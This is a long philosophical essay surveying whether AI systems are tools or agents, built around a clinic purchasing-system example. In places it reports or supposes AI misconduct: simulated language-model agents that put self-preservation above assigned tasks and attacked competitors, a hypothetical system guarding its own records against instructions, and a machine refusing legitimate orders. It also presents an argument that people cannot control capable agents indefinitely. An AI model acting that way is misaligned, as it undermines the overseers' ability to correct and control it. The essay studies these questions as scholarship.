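The claim about interactional asymmetry fits today's systems least well. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledged in 2024 that software built around a language model could make it less passive. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent and partly autonomous, since they accumulate experience over long periods and decide when to act instead of only answering requests. The clinic's system might check prices every night and place an order while everyone is asleep. Barandiaran and Almendros also said that a model never notices its mistakes unless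 prompted to look for them, but today's coding agents routinely test their own work and correct it without a new request.

The other two conditions have held up better. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) accepts that current agents are sophisticated automation, because they pursue tasks that people define and evaluate. Masumori aims to build an agent whose activity centres on keeping itself going, and to let it operate on real websites and online services. In earlier work, Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language-model agents in a simulated world where they had to gather resources to survive. When resources were scarce, some agents put self-preservation before their assigned tasks and attacked competitors.

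This result challenges the view that language models only follow instructions, but it isn't yet an example of normativity. The models were trained on many stories about creatures fighting to survive, so they may have been continuing a familiar one, and the underlying model lost nothing when a simulated agent starved. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer. A critic could object that its designer had given it the aim of survival, but the bacterium didn't choose that aim either, so the objection would apply to both.

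One can also question whether an agent needs to be at risk. An immortal being who wanted to help people would have nothing to fear from failure, yet it would seem to act for purposes of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that its character would still depend on what it did, so it could stop being the helpful being it was. Functionalists reject the requirement because they think agency depends on the role of a system's internal states, not on whether the system can sustain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can easily count as agents on this view.

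### Midtended agency

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they think these models change human agency considerably. They begin with someone writing without AI, which involves two loops centred on the writer. In one, the writer's hands, eyes and brain interact with the words on the screen, and the text partly grows out of this interaction. In the other, the writer steps back as an editor and thinks, "That is not what I meant."

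Now suppose a language model suggests how to continue each sentence. It has the writer's earlier documents, adapts as they type, and builds on the suggestions they have already accepted. The writer may find words on the screen that feel like their own although they never wrote them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, in which the machine contributes while the person's intention is still forming. In an extended process, such as Otto's use of his notebook, a person's thinking spreads into equipment, but the person still does the complicated work of bringing it together.

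*Generative midtended cognition* (2024), which develops this idea, compares it to a conversation in which a colleague suggests something and you adopt it as your own. But a colleague is usually visibly a separate person with a view to defend, whereas grey text suggested halfway through your sentence is easier to mistake for your own next thought.

In the clinic, the manager might start typing an instruction to the purchasing system: "Cut costs without". The software suggests "affecting delivery times", and the manager accepts. The manager had been about to write "affecting care", which would also have ruled out poor-quality gloves. The instruction belongs to the manager, who could have rejected the suggestion, but the software is part of the explanation for why the clinic ended up with it. This is a strong form of hybrid agency, and it doesn't require the software to have purposes.

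### Are the goals inside the system?

Engineers sometimes distinguish tools from agents by how a system is built. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) separate "agentic" systems, whose competence comes from workflows engineers designed around a model, from "agentive" systems, whose abilities arise within the system itself. They argue that genuine agency requires internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. Many current products are agentic, so by this standard they automate tasks without being agents.

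The table uses these five features to compare one possible version of the clinic's system with the kind of system the paper proposes.

| Feature | An agentic purchasing system | An agentive purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Software divides the manager's target into fixed steps | It divides large goals into smaller ones itself |
| Identity | A text file describes it as a purchasing assistant | Its identity develops with experience |
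| Decision-making | A workflow determines when it compares and when it buys | It simulates the results of an order before placing it |
| Self-regulation | A program stops it after 20 failed attempts | It learns to manage its own work |
| Learning | The vendor retrains it | It learns continually from real and simulated experience |

Downes (2026), who quotes the paper, draws attention to the last row. The system would keep changing its own parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, based on what happened while people used it. If the clinic's system did this, its behaviour after a year might depend more on that year's use than on what the vendor built.

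This is a useful way to describe how much a system can do without help, but a poor test of whether its goals are its own, because a goal can be inside a system and still come from outside it. In Mele's example, Beth's new values are in her head, but the dean's brainwashers put them there. Likewise, if an engineer moves the savings target from a text file into a model's parameters, the clinic is still the source of the target. People also keep their own purposes when they rely on external structure, just as a surgeon who works through a checklist still wants the patient to live.

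The distinction will probably also shift as technology changes, because developers can train a model to do what surrounding software used to do. Xing and colleagues want to encourage such training, and they expect agentive systems to remain under human oversight. So even if their approach succeeds, people could still use the resulting systems as instruments, as the police use dogs.

### The robot painter and the toaster

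David Holtgrave approaches the question from the user's side. Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, grants that we can describe AI systems as agents of some kind and asks whether we have any reason to. His argument can be set out like this:

1. When a person and a machine produce something together, we should treat the machine as an agent only if this explains the result better than treating the person as the sole agent.
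2. If the person has enough practical knowledge of the machine, we can explain the result, including what went wrong, by how they used it.
3. People can acquire such knowledge of AI.
4. So where a person is using an AI system, we have little reason to treat the system as an agent.

Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. The robot paints simple lines well but gets complicated pictures wrong, so the painter learns to give finer instructions and to anticipate what it will do. A bystander who sees the robot at work concludes that it made the picture, while the painter sees the robot as another painting tool, like a brush. Holtgrave thinks the bystander would agree with the painter if they knew the robot as well, and would blame any flaw in the picture on how the painter used it. Similarly, someone who burns their hair while trying to dry it with a toaster learns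 nothing by saying that the toaster wanted to burn it.

AI seems to differ from a simple tool like a toaster in two ways. First, even experts struggle to explain how a neural network reaches its output. Holtgrave replies that photographers don't need to know the physics of a camera to use it well. Second, AI can give different answers to the same request. But people can also use chance intentionally, as gamblers do when they throw dice and as the Dadaists did in art.

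These are good replies, but the argument's first premise is doubtful. An experienced police handler knows how a dog will respond to each command, and may rightly take the blame when it bites someone, but the dog is still an agent. Holtgrave would presumably say that a dog is an agent on other grounds, but then those grounds, rather than the handler's knowledge, settle the question.

Knowing how to work with an AI system may even consist partly in knowing its goals. A manager who has used the purchasing system for a year might say, "If you give it a target and no limit on delays, it will go for the cheapest supplier." This manager knows the system well and predicts its behavior from its aims. List would regard such successful prediction as provisional evidence of agency. Still, Holtgrave has a point about the first weeks of using a new system, when people who say "the AI decided to do that"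 often mean that they don't know what they did to cause it.

In his cases, the user also stays closely involved in the work. The painter refines each command and watches the result, much as someone revises a prompt until a chatbot writes a decent song. The clinic manager, by contrast, gives one instruction and comes back when the orders are in. Practical knowledge still helps the manager choose the instruction, but it explains fewer of the choices that follow.

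### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is relational. People attribute it to one another, and to other things, in particular social situations, and in doing so they settle who has to answer for what happened. On this view, an AI model can't have more agency than its predecessor in the way that it can have more parameters. The sociologists and anthropologists the paper draws on would say that Holtgrave and his opponents all make the mistake of treating agency as a property that a thing has or lacks.

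Timaite and Castelle draw some of their evidence from grammar. In Samoan and certain other languages, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", so an anthropologist can record who counts as a doer and in what circumstances. English makes it easier to leave the doer out. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as agent-like and others did not.

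They also have a practical worry that if a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product instead of the company when something goes wrong. In the clinic, the vendor would surely prefer news coverage that blamed an AI agent for cancelling the wrong contract to coverage that blamed the vendor for selling faulty software.

Their account supports the tool view less than their title might suggest. If agency is never a property of an individual, then "AI systems lack agency" is as confused as "AI systems have agency". And if people generally began to treat AI systems as answerable for what they do, the account would seem to make them agents, whatever went on inside them. That seems wrong when the question is whether a system has purposes. Whether the clinic's system would keep looking for cheap gloves after the manager dropped the target depends on how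 the system works, not on whether anyone holds it to account. The worry about blame is sound in either case, because a company can have an interest in calling its product an agent even if it is one.

### How a tool can favour something without wanting it

Timaite and Castelle also deny that AI is neutral, as Latour did of tools in general. A defender of the tool view can agree. Suppose the clinic's system scores two suppliers out of ten for price and punctuality, giving lower prices higher scores, and recommends the supplier with the higher weighted average.

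| | Price | Punctuality | Total if price counts for 80% | Total if each counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Supplier B | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

With the first set of weights the system recommends A, and with the second it recommends B. No setting is neutral, because any choice of weights favours one kind of supplier. If the vendor ships the software with price weighted at 80% and nobody changes it, thousands of clinics may gradually shift to cheap, unpunctual suppliers. Yet the formula only multiplies and adds, and has no purposes. The vendor may not have intended the shift either, if a programmer picked 80% as a placeholder and forgot about it.

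Nobody can read a language model's weights off a settings page. They result from the choice of training texts, the people who rate the model's answers and the instructions its developer writes. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that only a few organisations can afford to make these choices for the most powerful models, whereas in the age of the personal computer a teenage hacker had much the same computing power as anyone else. The suggested words "affecting delivery times" might come from a pattern in business writing that no one at the clinic has thought about.

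### Should AI remain a tool?

The normative claim that AI systems ought to be tools needs different arguments, because how AI is now doesn't settle how it ought to be. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that Aristotle's approach to ethics offers the best framework for dealing with AI. According to Margaryan, they conclude that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency.

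For Aristotle, flourishing consists largely in exercising one's abilities well, including the ability to deliberate about what to do, so a helper can't deliver it. *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, by Ober and Tasioulas, begins with a video in which the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki tells a group of technologists that he is disgusted by their work. The group wants a machine that can draw pictures as people do. An Aristotelian could say that people who stopped drawing because of such a machine would have lost something, even if it drew beautifully.

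This is a reason to leave some decisions to humans even when a machine would make them better. The Aristotelian argument is strongest for choices in which judgement and character matter, such as deciding what "not affecting care" should mean. It is weaker for tasks like comparing the prices of paper towels, which contribute little to most clinic managers' flourishing. A manager who hands that job to an AI system may have more time to think about patients.

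Margaryan compares three ways of thinking about AI, as a competitor that will displace people, as a collaborator, and as a tool. Margaryan objects that calling AI a collaborator puts people and machines on the same level, and cites critics who say that collaboration requires partners of similar status. That requirement is too strict, since a parent and a toddler can tidy a room together. Margaryan also argues that how we talk about AI affects how we design and govern it. This may be true, and may be a reason to avoid the word "collaborator", but it wouldn't make the word inaccurate.

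Another argument concerns safety. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of autonomous agency may be a safety feature, because something that creates its own norms can revolt as well as accept our commands. Shea thinks that recognising the difference between imposed purposes and one's own gives us the option of making AI systems more and more powerful as tools while living things remain the only source of purpose.

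The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Agents and Persons* project raises the possibility that mere tools would be easier to control but that machines developed as moral agents might look after our interests better. If the clinic manager told the purchasing system to buy stolen medicines, a moral agent would refuse, whereas a perfect tool would comply because it serves whoever uses it. A developer can give a tool a rule against buying stolen goods, but would have to think of the rule first or train the system to recognise what such rules have in common. But a machine with mistaken moral views could refuse a legitimate order, and the manager would then want to be able to overrule it.

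### "Tool AI" and the competition from agents

In an older debate, "tool" has another sense. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared advanced AI would pursue its goals at humanity's expense. He argued that it had neglected the possibility of "tool AI". In his sense, both a tool and an agent work out which action would best achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows its findings to a person, who decides what to do. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a route but doesn't drive you there. He thought a very advanced AI could work in the same way, and that this would make it much safer.

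The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which gave two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. First, a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will beat one that doesn't. Second, a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next, when to look something up and when to stop computing, so it should get better even at tasks that only call for an answer.

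The economic forecast has held up well. AI companies now compete to sell agents, and Chai and Railton (2026) observe that developers increasingly use AI systems' ability to act, because agency gives the systems and their users capacities that passive AI lacks. The record on intelligence is more mixed. Language models got much of their knowledge by predicting text that someone else had selected, a process in which the model makes very few choices. But developers then made them more capable by training them through trial and error and by letting them search, run programs and check the results, much as Gwern expected.

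None of this refutes the descriptive tool view, because Karnofsky's distinction is about who carries out an action and the tool view is about whose purposes the action serves. Whether the clinic's system counts as a tool depends on what "tool" means.

| What "tool" means | Is the clinic's system a tool? |
|---|---|
| It has no purposes of its own | Yes, if Shea is right |
| It recommends actions but doesn't carry them out | No, because it buys and cancels without asking |
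| It remains under human control | Yes, as long as the manager can stop it and knows when to |
| It adds nothing to its user's choices | No, because its way of comparing suppliers affects what the clinic buys |

Gwern's forecast creates a problem for the normative claim. If firms gain by removing the human from each decision, a general preference for tools won't stop them. Those who want people to keep making certain decisions will need rules that also bind competitors, or will have to show customers that the slower system is worth paying for.

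### Delegating a task and giving up control

People can give up control over decisions to an AI system whether or not it has aims of its own. A government could surrender its judgement to a formula, which has no aims, by promising to follow its recommendations. The government could also keep tight control over a machine that did have aims.

In extreme cases, delegating a task is easy to distinguish from giving up control. A passenger who lets a car drive has chosen the destination and can choose another tomorrow, whereas a society governed by an AI might have no one left with the power to change its course. Many cases fall in between, and they can shift over time. A clinic that lets a system buy its gloves has delegated a task. If every hospital in a country let the same system decide what to buy and closed their purchasing departments, the system would be setting a good part of the country's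 health policy, although nobody had voted to let it govern.

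## Why attribute more agency to AI systems?

People now delegate to AI systems many decisions that only people used to make. *AI is not a Tool* (van Biezen, 2025) gives this as a reason to drop the assumption that AI is a "dumb tool". Delegation alone is weak evidence of agency, because a government can also delegate decisions to a formula. A better argument is based on what a system can do once it has been given a decision to make. On this approach, agency has several parts that come in degrees, so a system may have a good deal of agency even if someone else set its goals.

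### Dung's five dimensions of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes each system by its position on five dimensions rather than classifying it as an agent or a non-agent.

- **Goal-directedness.** A system has a minimal degree of this if it seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, so that ascribing goals to it helps us predict what it does. It has a high degree if it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and then picks the action with the highest expected value.
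- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start acting without a specific prompt from someone. A highly autonomous one also learns about the world and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.
- **Efficacy.** This is impact on the world without someone else's help. It is low if a person supervises and corrects the system, and high if the system acts on the physical world unaided and unmonitored.
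- **Planning.** A system has a minimal degree of this if it has learned to value some outcomes for what they lead to. Its score rises with how far ahead it can plan.
- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons as reasons, and then endorse or revise them.

"Intentionality" has a narrower meaning here than in Ihde and Verbeek, who use it for any kind of directedness. Dung treats goal-directedness as the basis of the other four dimensions, so a system without it is not an agent. A pocket calculator is not an agent because it does sums without seeking or maintaining any state. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

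Dung's remarks on language models in this 2024 account mostly concern systems that only return text. The table applies the criteria to a chatbot of that kind, a thermostat, and an AI agent like the clinic's purchasing system.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Text-only chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | At least minimal, probably high |
| Autonomy | Minimal | None | Minimal, with some signs of more |
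| Efficacy | High, but only over temperature | None | Intermediate |
| Planning | None | Minimal | Substantial |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed, with a stronger case |

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C even when someone opens a window, so ascribing a goal to it helps somewhat in predicting what it will do. It turns the heating on without a prompt and warms the room without help. But it has learned nothing, and it can't treat one outcome as a step towards another.

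A chatbot responds only when prompted, and its text changes nothing until a reader acts on it. Dung suggests that we can best predict a large language model by treating it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. Reinforcement learning also rewards a system for reaching states that are useful later, which is enough for minimal planning. But a chatbot that can't retain what it learns between conversations can't plan very far ahead.

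The thermostat therefore scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy and efficacy but lower on at least one other dimension, and neither has more agency overall. This sounds odd because a thermostat controls only temperature. But autonomy and efficacy, as Dung defines them, measure how independent a system is, not how much it can do with that independence. That has to be assessed separately.

The AI agent's scores are based on what such systems now do. Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it checks what is on, reads reviews, considers the user's past preferences and buys the ticket. Harder tasks need longer plans. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane lists hacking technology start-ups and solving famous open problems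 in mathematics among these systems' recent feats, though he doubts that they are really agents. The clinic's system can place an order without help, but its efficacy is intermediate because it acts through software and relies on other people to make and deliver the gloves.

One could test whether an agent is highly goal-directed by adapting an experiment from animal psychology. Researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever. If the rat presses less as soon as it returns, it is using its knowledge of what the lever brings, but if it carries on as before, it is acting from habit. In the clinic, the manager could mention that the wards have stopped using a certain glove. The system would pass a similar test if it dropped its standing order for that glove without being told to. An agent that can read the message and work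 out what it implies should often pass.

Intentionality is the hardest dimension to score. Some evidence for belief-like states comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times, for both cities and landmarks. An AI agent can also appear to reflect by writing out its reasons, criticising them and changing its plan, but the text might not show what guides its choice. For AI systems, Dung counts both explicit reasoning in words and methods that track a system's internal representations as sources of evidence.

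None of the five dimensions mentions where a system came from, and Dung counts this as a virtue of the account. A definition that depended on origin could rule out artificial agents without examining them. But origin still affects how autonomous a system is. Dung says that if a system's dispositions are mostly built in, its designer still largely controls its behaviour, and that high autonomy requires an ability to form goals the designer didn't intend. A defender of the tool view can therefore accept the whole account and argue that autonomy is the dimension that matters and that today's AI agents score low on it.

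### Acting as a way of learning

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, also think of agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the floor for dust has them to a modest degree. It may follow much the same path across the floor as a speck of dust in a draught, but only the vacuum cleaner's path makes sense as part of a task.

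They add to Dung's account a reason to expect AI systems' agency to grow. Whenever a system acts on an expectation, the outcome can show that the expectation was wrong, so every action is also an experiment. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers report that its play improved as they removed human input. If this holds more widely, companies that want more intelligent tools will keep making them more independent.

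However, AlphaZero was independent only in choosing how to win, since its developers had set winning as its goal. Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still mostly set the goals of current AI agents, while the agents choose sub-goals and carry out plans. They deny that having goals set by others is part of what agency is, because humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans. They would like future systems to act as "genuine collaborators on joint tasks, with some critical perspective".

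### The intentional stance

Dung's minimal level of goal-directedness comes from Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to do what makes sense given both.

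Nobody could work out the clinic's next order from the physics of a data centre. The design stance doesn't help much either, because the language model's developers wrote no rules about gloves. Under the intentional stance, we treat the system as wanting to cut costs, so we can predict that it will probably switch to the cheaper supplier it has just found.

A critic may object that attributing agency to AI systems is only a convenient way of talking. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that the goal-directedness of AI systems is more apparent than real, because they optimise objectives that people specified in advance. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) answers a version of this objection by describing one system at several levels. A computer moves electricity through chips,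 performs logical operations and runs a word processor, and all three descriptions are true. Similarly, people consist of cells, each of which Dennett called "a mindless mechanism". List's reply counters the claim that a machine can't be an agent because it runs on algorithms, but it doesn't settle whether the machine's goals are its own.

Noema's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* (2026) draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to make a similar point. Someone who watches a cricket match and looks for the team spirit as something separate from the players and what they do has misunderstood the phrase. Ryle thought people make the same mistake when they look for a mind behind behaviour.

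The intentional stance depends on successful predictions, though, and people's impressions of agency are a poor substitute for them. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) proposes that because only living agents produced fluent, responsive speech throughout human evolution, the brain treats such speech as a sign of agency, even in users who know that a chatbot has no inner life. This is a hypothesis, but it can be tested, since it predicts that how human a system seems should depend on the signals it gives, whatever users believe about it.

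People can also miss agency that is there. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a program that recommends videos and learns to maximise viewing time. It has no body and does nothing until someone opens the site, so it lacks the features people usually use to recognise an agent. But it is flexible, learns well and pursues its objective effectively. Someone may keep watching two hours past their intended bedtime without ever thinking of the recommendations as working against them. Crook concludes that such systems are neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents.

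### Could an AI system have free will?

List thinks that AI systems could have free will if we ask no more of them than we ask of people. A judge who wants to know whether someone signed a contract freely doesn't ask whether they could have broken the laws of nature, or whether they chose the character they have. The judge wants to rule out such things as compulsion and sleepwalking. List proposes three conditions:

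1. **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List argues that any system that meets the first condition also meets the second. If we cite the goals of the clinic's system to explain why it chose supplier A, we have to assume that it could have chosen B, that it compared the two, and that this comparison led it to pick A.

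On List's view, a system can have more than one possible choice even if the computer running it is deterministic. Suppose engineers run the system with a fixed "seed", a number that determines all its random choices, so that the same input always produces the same order. If two suppliers are equally good, the system might choose A with seed 1 and B with seed 2. Only one order is possible given the full state of the computer, but either is possible given only the system's goals and information, which are the same in both runs. For List, the level of goals and information is the one that matters, because it gives the best explanation of what an agent does. A roulette wheel also has several possible outcomes if we leave out enough detail, but it has no goals and so fails the first condition.

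An engineer could test for causal control. On List's account, a goal controls an action if the system would not act that way without the goal, and would act that way with it in similar circumstances. The vendor could rerun the decision that cancelled the clinic's contract many times with slightly different price lists, with and without the savings target. The target controls the cancellation if the system cancels only when it has the target. If it cancels either way, something else is the cause, and the vendor should look for a bug.

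Frank Martela of Aalto University applies List's theory to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. According to his paper's abstract, such agents set their own goals, break them into concrete plans and refine their tactics in response to feedback. Martela argues that they have "functional" free will, meaning that we need to assume free will to understand their behaviour. One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the building game *Minecraft*. Voyager proposes its own next task, writes a program to carry it out, and saves the programs that work. However, its developers told it to discover as many different things as possible, so its goals still served one of theirs.

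In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they tell an AI system how to behave. He concludes that they need to know enough moral philosophy to teach the system to choose well in difficult situations.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's framework is ambiguous about functional autonomy. For example, a dog that steals a sausage wants it, could have left it alone, and takes it because it wants it. If List's three conditions are enough for free will, the dog has free will, even though it is only a minimal agent. List can accept this because he sets further conditions for moral agency. Functional free will is therefore a more modest property than its name suggests, and an AI system could have it without being a fitting target of blame.

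### Do AI agents have their own goals?

Cochrane's article appeared in November 2026, amid a debate over whether AI agents are conscious. He thinks we should first ask whether they have mental states at all, and he argues roughly as follows:

1. Every mental state is about something, as the philosopher Franz Brentano held in the 1870s.
2. Perceiving something or thinking about it is a task, which we perform to achieve a goal.
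3. So whether AI agents have minds depends on whether they have goals of their own.
4. The goals that ultimately drive AI agents come from the people who program and instruct them.
5. So we have little reason to think that AI agents have minds.

Cochrane acknowledges that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but he considers these meaningless apart from the human aims they serve. He compares them to running past a defender in football, which is mere activity unless the player is trying to score. A thermostat likewise regulates temperature without having the goal of doing so.

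The argument depends heavily on its second step. If a tune you dislike gets stuck in your head, your mental state is about the tune, but you aren't performing a task. The football example also supports the opposing view. A child may play only because their parents signed them up and still try hard to score, in which case the child has adopted the larger goal that the parents chose.

Cochrane would say that the child cares about something and the AI agent doesn't. He traces caring to life, arguing that living things keep rebuilding their own bodies and that their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep them alive. Shea also holds that AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, but he does not tie having purposes of one's own to biology in this way. But both face the same objection.

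### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Sebo's point that biology and upbringing shape human goals too leads to an objection with three steps:

1. If an imposed origin stopped a goal from being one's own, people would have no goals of their own.
2. People do have goals of their own.
3. So an imposed origin does not by itself stop a goal from being one's own.

The argument is valid, and few defenders of the tool view would deny its second step. Defenders of the view therefore need to find some other difference between people and AI systems.

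Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and came to endorse the values it taught them. Many philosophers doubt that such people are fully autonomous. Developers likewise impose values on AI systems through data and feedback, and the systems can't critically revise those values. Ordinary upbringing is different because it leaves a child able to disagree. Chai and Railton cite research showing that children begin at age three or four to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair.

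This is a good answer if the question is whether AI systems are autonomous in the moral philosopher's sense. It is less useful to Shea and Cochrane, who want to distinguish living things from machines, because a bacterium can't revise its values either. It also depends on AI systems lacking this ability, which future systems might acquire.

A desire can be someone's own even if somebody else planned it. Suppose parents select an embryo with genes for musical talent because they want a pianist for the family band. If their daughter grows up to love the piano, that love is hers. So the fact that the vendor wanted a system that saves money, whereas evolution had no aims for anyone, may not show that the system's goals aren't its own.

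The defender has a stronger argument in Barandiaran and Almendros's point about what success does for the system itself. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive, whereas cheap gloves benefit the clinic and not its purchasing system. Crook notes that a recommender system persists by pursuing its objective well enough to remain in use, which faintly resembles survival. People also breed and train guide dogs to be useful, but the dogs get hungry and want to chase squirrels, whatever their owners need. No one has shown that the clinic's system has any such concerns apart from its work.

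This seems the best answer to the objection, but it changes the tool view. The clinic's system now counts as a tool because it pursues nothing beyond the target it was given, rather than because somebody made it and set that target. Evidence could show that this is false. Suppose the system kept trying to preserve its own records, whatever task the clinic gave it, and accepted worse prices to do so. If no instruction or reward from its developers explained this, the claim that it only serves other people's purposes would look much weaker.

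### Can agency give an AI system interests?

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas kicking a bicycle wrongs only its owner. According to Dung, the dominant view bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough for moral status, but they disagree more about whether it is necessary. Several have suggested that some form of agency would be enough, even without consciousness.

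The argument from agency might go like this:

1. A system with goals can do well or badly by them, even if it feels nothing.
2. If it can also reflect on its goals and endorse them, it cares about them in a sense.
3. What a being cares about in this way matters morally.
4. So a system with this kind of agency would have moral status, whether or not it was conscious.

The argument needs its second step because having goals isn't enough for moral status. A thermostat does badly when someone leaves a window open, but that person hasn't wronged it. The ability to plan isn't enough either, although it could affect what a being with moral status has to lose. For example, death may be worse for a being with long-term goals, because it frustrates them. Dung doesn't endorse the argument, but suggests that reflective endorsement, the highest level of intentionality, could be what makes a being's interests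 count morally.

We can test the idea by imagining that someone changes the goal instead of meeting it. If the manager drops the savings target, the clinic's system no longer falls short of anything, and nothing seems lost. But if someone secretly changed a pianist so that she no longer cared about music, she would have lost something, even if she felt satisfied afterwards. Defenders of the argument from agency can explain the difference by saying that the pianist had endorsed her love of music. On this view, a machine that had endorsed its goals could also lose something if someone changed them.

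Others think the explanation leaves out the most important fact, that the pianist is conscious. If a system has no conscious experience, a frustrated goal cannot be bad for it. Formosa and colleagues hold that moral status of this kind requires consciousness, but they think future systems might achieve a limited form of moral agency without it. Such a machine could have duties to people without people having any to it, the reverse of our relationship with a small child.

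The third step matters most, and thought experiments don't settle it. Philosophers sometimes imagine "Vulcans", who are conscious and have plans but never feel pleasure or pain. Most people would think it wrong to kill one for convenience. That counts against the view that moral status requires pleasure or pain. But because Vulcans are conscious, it doesn't show that agency without consciousness is enough for moral status.

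Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have conscious experiences, though they add that scientists understand very little about what produces such experiences. Information Age reports that researchers at Anthropic think their systems may well be conscious, while the head of Microsoft AI calls this view misguided. A high score on Dung's five dimensions wouldn't show which view is right, because Dung defines them without mentioning experience.

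### Bryson's case against building machines we would owe anything

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson started from the maker's choices in a paper she called *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she assumed that robots are not persons. One can set out her case like this:

1. People decide what robots are like, including what goals and needs they have.
2. So people can decide whether to build robots to which they would have obligations.
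3. Such obligations would take resources and concern away from people, and treating robots as persons would let owners and makers shift responsibility onto them.
4. So people should build robots to which they owe nothing.

A fire in the clinic illustrates her point. If losing the purchasing system were a moral tragedy, someone might have to choose between carrying out a patient and a server. An engineer can prevent this dilemma by keeping a backup elsewhere and not giving the system a fear of being switched off.

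This is a strong argument about what to build, but it doesn't cover how to treat a machine that someone has built anyway. A couple may have good reasons not to have a child, but those reasons wouldn't excuse neglecting the child if they had one anyway.

The second step also assumes that makers know which features would create obligations. If consciousness does, nobody knows how to ensure that a system lacks it. If planning and reflection do, makers may not want to leave them out, because they are useful. Dung points to strong financial and scientific incentives to build systems with more agency.

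Chai and Railton recommend nearly the opposite policy, in which highly capable AI agents gradually take part in decisions that affect them. They think it is probably wishful thinking that people can control such agents indefinitely, and they ask whether we can expect AI agents to treat us better than we treat them. Their argument is mainly about prudence. A company may have good reasons to negotiate with a rival without supposing that the rival has feelings, and people could likewise have reasons to cooperate with a powerful machine that had no moral status.

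### Does it matter if the AI system is part of a hybrid?

Working with a person can make up for what an AI system lacks. A text-only chatbot and a manager who follows its every suggestion can together order gloves, which the chatbot can't do alone. The pair has efficacy in Dung's sense, but the chatbot still has none, because it can't affect anything without the manager.

List makes a similar point about free will. He thinks that if an AI system had free will, it would belong to the whole agent and not to the computer the agent runs on, just as a person has free will and their brain does not. So if the clinic with a glove committee is an agent, the software on the committee doesn't necessarily share the clinic's capacities.

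Organisations are also a problem for the argument that agency is enough for moral status. A well-run clinic acts without prompting, plans years ahead, and can review its aims at a board meeting and decide to keep them. If reflective agency were enough, closing the clinic could wrong the clinic itself as well as its patients and staff, which few people believe. A defender might reply that a clinic reflects only through its members, whose interests we already count. Those who think moral status requires consciousness have a simpler explanation, since hardly anyone thinks a clinic feels anything. They can also accept Chai and Railton's observation that the law holds companies accountable without assuming that a company has a unified mind or moral emotions.

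A hybrid changes what we owe to the people in it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Burning Otto's notebook would seriously wrong him, although the notebook has no interests. A company that shuts down the program behind a paralysed user's robotic arm takes away part of what that user can do. An AI system doesn't gain moral status by becoming part of a hybrid, but others may have strong reasons to protect it for the sake of the person who depends on it.

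## Who makes the decisions when people work with AI?

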